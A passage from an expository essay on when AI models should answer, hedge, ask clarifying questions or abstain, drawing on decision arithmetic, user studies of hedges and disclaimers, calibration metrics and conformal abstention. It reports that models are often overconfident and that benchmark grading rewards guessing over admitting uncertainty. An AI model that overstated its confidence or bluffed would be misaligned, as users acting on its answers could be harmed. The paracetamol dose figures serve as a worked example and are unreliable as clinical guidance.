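A small chance of misreading halves the upper threshold, because a parent who misreads "500" as "250" will keep home a child who needs a blood test. If the parent thinks they are probably children's tablets and *q* is 10%, the assistant should ask. If *q* is 60%, it should say "go now", even though asking would be worthwhile if the parent were certain to read the packet correctly. The loss from asking might rise from 0.1 to 1 if the packet is at a grandparent's house across town. At about 1.9, nearly the loss from a needless visit, the assistant should never ask.

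The same test shows which facts to ask for. If the child took one 250 mg tablet, her weight doesn't matter, because any seven-year-old would be far below 75 mg/kg. If she took ten 500 mg tablets, her weight hardly matters either, because only a child above 67 kg would be under the threshold. But four 500 mg tablets would put a child under about 27 kg above the threshold and a heavier one below it, so the advice depends on her weight. A child over the threshold needs assessment however long ago she swallowed the tablets, but the timing affects how long the parent can spend looking for the packet. There is time to look after one hour, but after seven the parent should leave for the hospital and let someone else look if possible, because the antidote is most reliable in the first eight hours.

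A search resolves a different kind of uncertainty. It can find the threshold that local hospitals use, but not how many tablets are missing. It usually delays the user by only a few seconds, so it is worthwhile in a wide range of cases. The assistant should still skip it when even the worst plausible result wouldn't change the advice.

Replies to questions are rarely a clean yes or no. A parent may write "four, I think, but it could be six". Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, criticises the 1980 model for treating graded test results as if they were only positive or negative. The best cut-off for calling a graded result positive depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A model with a fixed cut-off therefore undervalues the test, and doctors who follow it test too little. An assistant that recorded the parent's reply as "four" would lose the most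 important part, that it could be six.

Often the assistant can avoid waiting for a reply by giving advice for each possible answer: "If the packet says 500 mg, take her in now. If it says 250 mg, four tablets are below the level at which a seven-year-old of her weight needs assessment." This hedge replaces a question, so the parent can act even if the phone battery dies. It works well when there is one unknown with two outcomes. Three unknowns create too many cases for a worried parent to follow, so the assistant should ask for the facts and do the arithmetic itself.

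Asking questions also has a less obvious drawback: people check the assistant's replies less after answering them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or getting a smart lock installed. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three prepared replies, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by offering installation in two weeks to someone who needed it within one.

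| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted more replies, which was partly reasonable, since the replies matched the preferences they had just given. But they were worst at catching faults in the parts the questions had covered. They accepted 60% of replies with faults there, compared with 43% of replies with faults elsewhere. At these rates, asking questions has to cut an assistant's errors by a quarter just to keep the number of accepted errors the same. A parent would probably read a reply about an overdose more carefully than one about earbuds, but the assistant should still repeat the facts it has used ("for four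 500 mg tablets and a weight of 20 kg") so that the parent has another chance to spot a mistake.

### Wording that helps the reader decide

Hedges differ in what they let a reader do. Suppose someone asks when they must respond to a court claim, and the assistant thinks the date is 12 June. It could add any of these:

| Kind of hedge | Example | Use to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "I'm about 90% sure of this date." | Shows whether checking is worth the trouble |
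| Named condition | "It would be earlier if the papers reached you before 29 May." | Gives a fact to check, and the direction of the error |
| Next step | "Ring the court office with your claim number and ask them to confirm the date." | Gives a way to find out |
| Blanket disclaimer | "I'm an AI and can make mistakes. Please consult a lawyer." | Little, if it appears on every legal answer |

The most useful hedge is often one that names the condition the answer depends on, because the reader may already know whether it applies. Suggesting a next step helps readers who don't know, provided they can take it. For example, advice to ring the court is useless on a Sunday evening if the deadline is midnight.

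A stated probability helps only if it is accurate, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models tend to be overconfident, especially on hard tasks. Words such as "probably" are even less precise. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to choose words that match their confidence, using a meta-analysis of the probabilities people assign to 35 such expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". Without such training, a model's hedging words don't reliably reflect its internal confidence, according to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026).

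Models may also hedge least with the users who most need it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier findings that models use little hedging language, and that they explain probabilities less often when the situation is more severe or the user sounds anxious.

### Experiments on hedged answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment on the choice between answering, hedging and abstaining. In 2023, the researchers gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time, and everyone could search the web. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers attached the hedges at random, so a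 hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. The group with no AI did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss.

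The hedges carried no information, so any benefit had to come from readers checking or thinking harder. They seem to have done so selectively. In the first-person group, people accepted 89% of right answers with a hedge and 92% without one, but 48% of wrong answers with a hedge and 56% without one. The group was also about as accurate on plain answers (74%) as on hedged ones (76%), which suggests that seeing some hedges made people more careful with every answer.

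These acceptance rates can replace the assumed ones in the three-way calculation. With the same costs, and treating anyone who rejected an answer as having received none, hedging is still the best action between 87% and 97% confidence, but the benefit is small. At 90% confidence, a hedged answer has a value of −0.18, against −0.30 for a plain answer and −0.50 for abstaining. The payoffs assumed at the start would have given the hedge a value of +0.14, but they were based on only 19% of readers acting on a hedged wrong answer. In the experiment, almost half did.

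Readers also need a way to act on their doubts. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right, using only its written explanations. The models' internal probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. The participants' judgments did so only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

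The team then selected the cases in which the wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, readers were better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. The models are old, but a reader today who learns that an answer is doubtful and has no other source to check would face the same obstacle. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the web, which may be why hedging improved their accuracy.

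More detailed displays of uncertainty don't reliably help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested 192 people on eight medical questions, with AI answers that were again wrong half the time. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and others saw doubtful words shaded in red. None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one.

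Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With scores for each reasoning step, participants checked less, opening links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. Perhaps a detailed display makes people think someone has already checked the answer. The scores came from a small 2024 model, and the researchers deliberately kept the overconfident ones, so better estimates might have helped more. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a number next to an answer will make people careful.

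### Experiments on disclaimers

A useful hedge makes readers less likely to follow wrong advice without making them less likely to follow right advice. A fixed disclaimer can do this by reminding readers to check, even though it can't tell them which answers to doubt. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test, see advice from GPT-4o, and answer again. Among people whose first answer differed from the advice, 66% switched when the advice was right and 56% when it was wrong. When the advice ended with a reminder to verify it, 71% switched when it was right and only 44% when it was wrong.

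The reminder did not clearly improve the same people's estimates of how many beans were in a jar, perhaps because a photograph gives a reader little to verify. Each person saw the reminder only a few times, whereas someone who uses an assistant every day for a year sees its disclaimer thousands of times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer, as hospital staff learn to ignore alarms.

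Disclaimers on medical answers have had mixed results. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and fever in a child. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for replies without one. The content of the replies probably mattered more than the disclaimer. The 89% was for a reply that called heartburn "never dangerous", which only 11% of participants thought was accurate.

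Participants often didn't read tentative wording as tentative. One reply told a user with a headache and disturbed vision that it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". Participants rated how confident it sounded at 4.3 out of 7 on average, and 36% wrongly judged the advice accurate. "Probably" expresses doubt, but "just" plays down the danger, and a frightened reader may notice only "just". The study is exploratory. It recorded what people said they would do and didn't vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so it can't show how much a disclaimer changes behaviour.

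A disclaimer can make some people trust an answer more. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people and found no significant effect from moving a disclaimer or making it bold. One respondent said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. The sample is too small to show how common this reaction is.

Denecke and Gabarron recommend warnings that fit the symptom and include a concrete instruction. Their example for chest pain begins, "This could be a heart attack. Please call emergency services". It expresses uncertainty about the diagnosis but not about what to do. The consequences of a mistake in the chest pain example also require this.

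### Does hedging mainly protect the provider?

Many users suspect that an assistant hedges for its maker's benefit. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study thought that the AI did so "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". The suspicion is reasonable, because a disclaimer takes almost no effort to add and shifts the blame for an error to the user who didn't consult a professional.

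The three-way calculation shows where this would hurt users. Suppose that a disclaimer shields the provider from most complaints, so the provider counts a hedged error as a loss of 0.5 when the user loses 4. The provider will then hedge at every confidence up to 98%, while the user would want hedging only between 76% and 97%. The extra hedging between 97% and 98% makes little difference. The harm comes below 76%, where the provider gives answers it should have withheld. At a confidence of 50%, the user loses 1.7 on average from a hedged answer, compared with 0.5 from silence. Relying on disclaimers can therefore make a provider reckless, although they are usually criticised as excessive caution.

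The objection is much weaker against specific hedges. "It would be earlier if the papers reached you before 29 May" could itself be wrong, so it helps the user while exposing the provider to more criticism. Effective hedging also works against the provider's commercial interests. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while impersonal ones did not. Denecke and Gabarron cite evidence that many commercial chatbots have dropped their medical disclaimers, which a company concerned only with liability would be unlikely to do.

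In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions left people more satisfied but less watchful. A provider that judged its assistant by user ratings would therefore train it to ask more questions and hedge less, whether or not its answers improved. To find out whether hedges or questions help users, the provider would have to count hedged errors as errors and measure how often people act on wrong answers with and without each.

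## What the rule demands of confidence estimates

All the thresholds so far for answering, hedging and asking assume that *p* is known. In practice, the developer has to estimate *p* for each draft answer, and estimates that are a few points too high can make the rule worse than always abstaining.

### Five ways to estimate confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next one. The confidence estimate that takes the least computation is the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This average measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", which a model wrote as five tokens. The model gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but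 the rest of the phrase was almost inevitable after it, so the average was 0.754.

Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how probable five small open models' answers were after different prompts. The average probability was 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers, but 0.149 after little more than the bare question. A threshold chosen under one prompt may therefore be useless under another.

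A developer can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next token. The resulting score, known as P(True), is less affected by wording because the model only has to choose between two words.

Asking the model for a percentage is simpler still, and it can be used with commercial models whose makers keep the internal probabilities private. But small models give unreliable percentages. Those with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026).

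Another method generates several answers to the same question and counts how many agree. Disagreement is a good sign that the model is guessing, but a model can make the same mistake ten times in a row. Ren and colleagues describe a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia would all fit, but a model trained on much more text about flu may answer "flu" every time. Each extra answer also takes about as much computing as the first.

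Finally, a developer can train a separate scorer on graded answers. The scorer can use the question and answer as input, or it can be a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites probes that ranked right answers above wrong ones 60% to 80% of the time, on questions where the models' stated percentages did little better than chance. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), a probe was generally the best method for two of three models, and stated confidence was best for the third.

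No confidence method is best for every kind of medical question either. Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods on open-ended diagnoses by Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, two older models. Having the model state its confidence as a percentage worked best on two sets of consultations but poorly on cases from medical licensing exams, where measuring agreement between sampled answers worked best. One token-based score ranked Llama's right diagnoses above its wrong ones 77% of the time on the exam cases, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, on one set of consultations. A developer therefore has to test a method on the kind of question the assistant will receive.

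All 27 methods also fail to check whether the patient has said enough to support a diagnosis. Stomach pain and fever, for example, fit food poisoning, appendicitis and a urinary infection. Ren and colleagues' method looks up the expected symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and checks which ones the patient has mentioned, left out or contradicted. It ranked diagnoses better than the existing methods on all three sets of cases. The same approach would suit the parent's question about paracetamol, where not knowing the tablets' strength matters more than any doubt about the toxic dose.

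### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

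Two hypothetical models show why a gate needs both. Each drafts answers to the same 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 19, and abstaining scores zero, so the threshold is 95%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all 1,000 | 100% on 500, 98% on the other 500 |
| Share right | 80% | 99% of the first 500, 61% of the rest |
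| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score with the gate at 95% | 0 (releases nothing) | −3,000 (releases everything) |
| Score after recalibration | 0 | +400 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for gating, because its confidence is the same for every draft and a gate can only release all of them or none. Model B is badly overconfident, and releasing all its drafts would be disastrous. But its confidence does separate good drafts from bad ones, so the developer only has to correct the percentages. Once "100%" is corrected to 99% and "98%" to 61%, the gate releases 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

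Correcting the labels is called recalibration. The developer grades a few hundred answers and fits a curve that converts each raw score into a probability. Logistic recalibration uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*az* + *b*))

Here *z* is the raw score, such as the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases, which can follow more shapes but needs more data. Neither method can rank a good answer above a bad one if the raw score ranked them the other way, so recalibration can fix Model B but not Model A.

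It also works less well on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a training method that makes models' stated confidence more accurate. With confidence averaged over several sampled answers, training reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of data. On unfamiliar kinds, the gap fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is still larger than the gap on familiar kinds before training.

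Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for 15 commercial models on 200 four-option questions, including spatial puzzles, arithmetic and facts that no model could know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. All 15 models now have successors.

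The Brier score mixes accuracy, calibration and discrimination. A model that was right 90% of the time and gave every answer a confidence of 90% would score 0.09, better than any model in the test, even though a gate could not use that confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer should therefore measure calibration and discrimination separately.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to resolve each of 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 62%, and it resolved about 10%. But it had usually given higher estimates to the conjectures it went on to resolve. Its estimates were far too high to use as probabilities, but like Model B's, they carried some information as a ranking. Research mathematics is much harder than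 most users' questions, so the size of the error probably doesn't carry over to them.

### Accuracy near the threshold

Good calibration on average can hide harmful errors. Suppose again that a correct answer gains 1 point, an error loses 19, and abstaining scores 0. A model assigns 97% confidence to some answers, but only 90% of them are correct. If the 97% were accurate, these answers would average 0.97 − 0.03 × 19 = +0.40 points each. They actually average 0.90 − 0.10 × 19 = −1.00, so the user would be better off by 1 point per answer if the model abstained.

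The same model might assign 60% confidence to an equal number of other answers and be right on 67% of them. Its average confidence and average accuracy would then both be 78.5%, so a test that compared only the averages would miss both errors. The overconfidence at 97% still does harm because it lifts answers over the threshold, and the underconfidence at 60% does not offset that harm because the gate withholds those answers anyway.

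A much larger error elsewhere can be harmless. If a model assigns 30% confidence to answers that are right half the time, it is off by 20 points, but a gate at 95% leads to the right decision either way. Expected calibration error, the popular summary of miscalibration, sorts answers into bins (usually ten) by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across them. A gap at 30% counts as much as one at 97% if the bins hold the same number of answers.

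*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average calibration error of 0.12 on a task of filling gaps in proofs. Among answers with the highest level of confidence, GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 and Gemini's was 0.12. Only GPT-5.2 was suitable for a high threshold, which the average doesn't show. For most of the models tested, calibration errors were largest at high or very high confidence, where the threshold for answering dangerous questions has to be set.

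Two models can also state the same confidence and deserve it to very different degrees. In a chart-reading test, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, recorded these results:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Right | Value per answer if an error costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | −2.14 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence no longer matched its accuracy well when the task changed. On questions about a set of financial documents, its accuracy was 83% even when it received only the documents that held the answer. Sánchez warns that models state the same confidence on these questions whether they are right or wrong.

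A gate can release too many answers even when those answers are accurate overall. Suppose it releases 400 answers that are right 99% of the time and 100 just above the threshold that are right 85% of the time. Together they are right 96.2% of the time, which meets a 95% standard, and they score +120. Without the 100 borderline answers, the score would be +320. An auditor should therefore separately grade the answers just above the threshold and those just below it, in case the gate is also withholding good ones.

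### How many graded answers a high threshold needs

A developer who wants to claim that an assistant's released answers are right at least 99% of the time has to grade a sample. If the true accuracy were exactly 99%, the chance of *n* answers in a row without an error would be 0.99 to the power *n*. This falls below 5% at 299 answers. About 300 faultless answers are therefore the minimum for making the claim with 95% confidence, and every error raises the number:

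| Claimed accuracy | Answers needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

(As a rule of thumb, a faultless run of *n* answers leaves room for an error rate of up to 3/*n*.)

By this standard, GPT-5.6 Sol's 97.1% accuracy on charts is weaker evidence than it seems. The model made three errors in 102 answers, which is compatible with a true error rate of 7%, and the answers came from only 34 questions.

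A model that is slightly more accurate than claimed can still fail the test. If its true accuracy is 99.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting 299 answers right in a row. The developer will usually need a larger sample that allows for some errors, and has to fix its size in advance. Repeating the small test until one run has no errors would not support the claim.

The numbers refer to released answers, so a gate that releases one draft in five needs about 1,500 questions to produce 299 answers. Each kind of question also needs its own test, because three hundred correct answers about adult doses are little evidence about children's doses and no evidence about court deadlines. Fifty kinds of question would need about 15,000 graded answers, or about 34,000 if the developer wanted to be 95% sure that all fifty claims were true. A pharmacist or lawyer who took two minutes over each answer would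 need 500 hours to grade 15,000. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford that, though it would have to pay again for each new model. Finding 299 realistic examples of a rare emergency may be harder than paying for the grading.

### A learned selector that helped on one dataset and not on another

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) report the most useful recent experiment on gating. They had Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, draft short answers to 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 500 questions from NQ-Open that people had typed into Google. They then compared two gates on the same drafts.

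The simpler gate used the model's P(True) score, recalibrated on 500 graded TriviaQA answers. Recalibration cut its Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 but left its AUROC at 0.779. The other gate used a learned selector, a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters. The team trained it on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether a draft was right. After recalibration on the same 500 answers, the selector had a Brier score of 0.154 and an AUROC of 0.852.

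The team set thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. On average across the two, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of released answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. A better estimate of confidence can therefore increase coverage and reduce errors together, which moving the threshold can't do. The extra labels alone don't explain the gain, because refitting the P(True) curve on the same 8,000 graded answers hardly changed the results.

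The next table gives the results at each threshold, with net benefit converted into right answers per 1,000 questions, as in the decision curves above. Always abstaining scores zero.

| Dataset and threshold | Gate | Coverage | Wrong among released | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | P(True) | 40.2% | 23.0% | +138 |
| | Selector | 40.9% | 16.2% | +220 |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | P(True) | 0.1% | 0% | +1 |
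| | Selector | 20.9% | 11.3% | +52 |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | P(True) | 21.2% | 63.2% | −171 |
| | Selector | 14.7% | 45.7% | −45 |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | P(True) | 0.2% | 100% | −11 |
| | Selector | 4.3% | 33.8% | −54 |

Most of the extra coverage on TriviaQA came at the higher threshold, where the P(True) gate released only two answers out of 2,000. On NQ-Open, both gates did worse than a system that answered nothing. The selector still ranked the drafts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648 for P(True). But Terven and colleagues had recalibrated it only on TriviaQA, and its probabilities were far too high on NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.85, a third of the released answers were wrong.

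Some of those errors came from the grading, which accepted only exact matches with a list of reference answers. In a partial check, a reviewer found that 40 responses marked wrong were right. Correcting them brought the selector's average score on NQ-Open close to zero, with a margin of error that includes both a small gain and a small loss. So the evidence that the selector does harm there is not strong, but it also does not show that the selector does better than always abstaining.

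The team also trained the model to choose between answering and writing "IDK", but this brought no consistent gain. A gate outside the model avoids the separate problem of whether models act on their own confidence. Errors on either dataset matter far less than errors about an overdose, and a threshold of 0.85 corresponds to an error penalty of only 5.7. If changing from one set of factual questions to another can erase the benefit at that level, a developer has no reason to expect a gate tuned on exam questions to work at a threshold of 0.99 on messages from worried parents.

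### Conformal abstention

Developers can choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for language models. The developer collects *n* questions with known answers, has the model answer each one several times, and uses the agreement between its answers as the measure of confidence. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the wrong answers, *k*, that the gate would have released, then picks the lowest threshold at which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the chosen limit. With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the gate may release up to 49 wrong answers.

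On average, the assistant will then answer at most 5% of new questions wrongly. This holds for any model and any confidence score, however poor, because a poor score makes the gate abstain more often.

The 5% is a share of all questions, not just those answered. If the gate answers only one question in five, a quarter of its answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit. A user with a high-stakes question wants to know how often released answers are wrong, and a low error rate across all questions can badly mislead them.

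*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents a method for limiting the errors among the answers given. For each candidate threshold, the method calculates the highest error rate compatible with the graded sample, using the same statistics as the table of sample sizes. It then picks the most permissive threshold for which that rate is within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the risk level is unattainable, so the developer knows not to deploy the gate.

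This kind of guarantee fits the rule better. If the developer sets the limit at 1 − *t*, at least a share *t* of the released answers are right, so the gate does at least as well as always abstaining. But the guarantee requires more data, because trying 20 candidate thresholds gives 20 chances of a lucky result. Dong and Shinnou correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each threshold. With that correction, the smallest error-free sample that can meet a 99% standard rises from 299 answers to 597.

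Both guarantees assume that new questions and the graded ones are exchangeable, as if they had all been drawn from the same pool and shuffled. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting such guarantees without this assumption. The assumption will often fail for a deployed assistant, because the questions it receives change with the news, the season and its users.

Changing the prompt can also break the guarantee. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for Qwen3-4B, a small model, that was meant to keep its error rate on the school science questions it answered below 10%. When they changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% of its answers were wrong. A new threshold reduced errors to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Companies often change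 their assistants' instructions, and each change could invalidate a guarantee without anyone noticing.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tries to drop the assumption by adjusting the threshold as feedback arrives. That could work where the assistant soon gets feedback on whether it was right, but for health questions it seldom will. Fewer than a third of the users whom webPOISONCONTROL advised to stay home reported back, even though it had asked them to.

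No threshold on agreement can catch an error that the model makes every time. The guarantee still holds, because such errors also appear in the graded sample and count towards the limit, but if there are too many of them, the assistant has to abstain on every question. The guarantee also counts every error equally, so the developer would need separate limits for wrong "stay home" and "go now" answers.

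### Calibration within groups of users

Confidence can also be calibrated over all questions but wrong for a particular group of people. Suppose an assistant gives 900 answers a confidence of 96%. Of these, 600 are about adults and are right 99% of the time, and 300 are about children and are right 90% of the time. Overall, 96% are right, so the confidence is perfectly calibrated. With an error penalty of 19, answers about adults are worth +0.80 each on average and answers about children −1.00. Ordinary recalibration can't fix this because, as *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) points out, it uses only the confidence score, which is the same here for both groups.

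In 2020, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found that letting image and text classifiers abstain when unsure made them more accurate on average but often widened the accuracy gaps between groups (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*). When classifiers judged whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the half of cases they were most confident about raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a test on photographs, the worst-off group's accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the classifier was most confident about that group when it was wrong. Training the classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention greatly reduced the problem.

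Groups can also be harmed by getting fewer answers. Models tend to be less certain about people who are rare in their training data, according to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a model with a confidence threshold therefore abstains most often on the smallest groups. Withholding the answer may still be right if the uncertainty is accurate, but those people then suffer more of the harm from unanswered questions, and they may also have the least access to other help.

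The best recent evidence on language models comes from medicine. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave nine models 2,364 questions from American medical licensing exams, then added a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion that was meant to be irrelevant to the answer. They measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers.

Adding a sentence that said the patient was homosexual lowered all nine models' accuracy, by between 0.3 and 7.2 percentage points, and worsened their Brier scores. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points but its confidence fell by only 0.1, so a gate based on confidence would have had almost no signal of the decline. GPT-5.1 was the most robust, losing 1.4 points on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.8 when the sentence said the patient was heterosexual. When it had to write its own answers, the losses were 3.8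 and 0.6 points respectively. In one of those cases, it replaced a correct explanation of a patient's kidney failure with one based on HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and remained highly confident.

For GPT-5.1 the effects are modest, and Testoni and Calixto note that some of these details may correlate with particular conditions. But users do mention such details, and a threshold of 0.95 or 0.99 leaves little room for a loss of three or four points. Calibration can also depend on language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) covered more than 100 languages and found systematic differences between English and the others, so a threshold tested only in English may not hold for a parent who writes in Somali.

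The usual remedy is multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a chosen list, even where the groups overlap. If medicine is on the list, for example, confidence has to be accurate on average for medical questions in particular, as *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) explains. The developer must choose the groups, and the requirement doesn't cover a group that nobody thought of.

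Salem and colleagues measured how much protecting each group can reduce coverage, using easy, medium and hard science questions as the groups. They set a single threshold for a 10% error limit on an equal mix of the three, then raised the share of hard questions to half. Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for each group eliminated these failures. A stricter version, designed to keep every group within the limit at the same time, also had no failures on the original mix but cut coverage from 85% to 48%.

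If a question fails its group's threshold, the stricter version tests it against a general threshold, which it sets using only questions that failed the first test. These questions are harder than average, so the general threshold has to be strict, which accounts for most of the 37 points of lost coverage. About 11 of those points were lost instead because the stricter version requires stronger evidence for every threshold, so that all of them hold at once.

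Small groups also need enough data of their own. Twenty-five graded answers can't support a 90% standard even if all of them are right, so a group with that few can't have its own threshold. The assistant must then either abstain for that group or use a threshold set mostly for other people. To ease that choice, a developer with a limited budget should oversample small groups instead of sampling questions in proportion to how often people ask them. A random sample of 3,000 would include only about 30 from a group that sends 1% of messages, a tenth of what a 99% standard requires.

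## Whether models act on their confidence and on stated costs

An accurate confidence estimate helps only if it is used to decide how to respond. Without a separate gate, the model that drafts an answer also decides whether to give it. To follow the rule, the model would have to compare its confidence with a threshold that reflects the costs. Experiments suggest that confidence influences which questions models decline, but that the stated cost of an error influences this much less than it should.

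### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Kalai and colleagues show that under this grading some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

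*Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a score of 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they tend to favour models that guess. The paper compares these models to students who bluff in exams, except that students also learn outside school that bluffing can have bad consequences.

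Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

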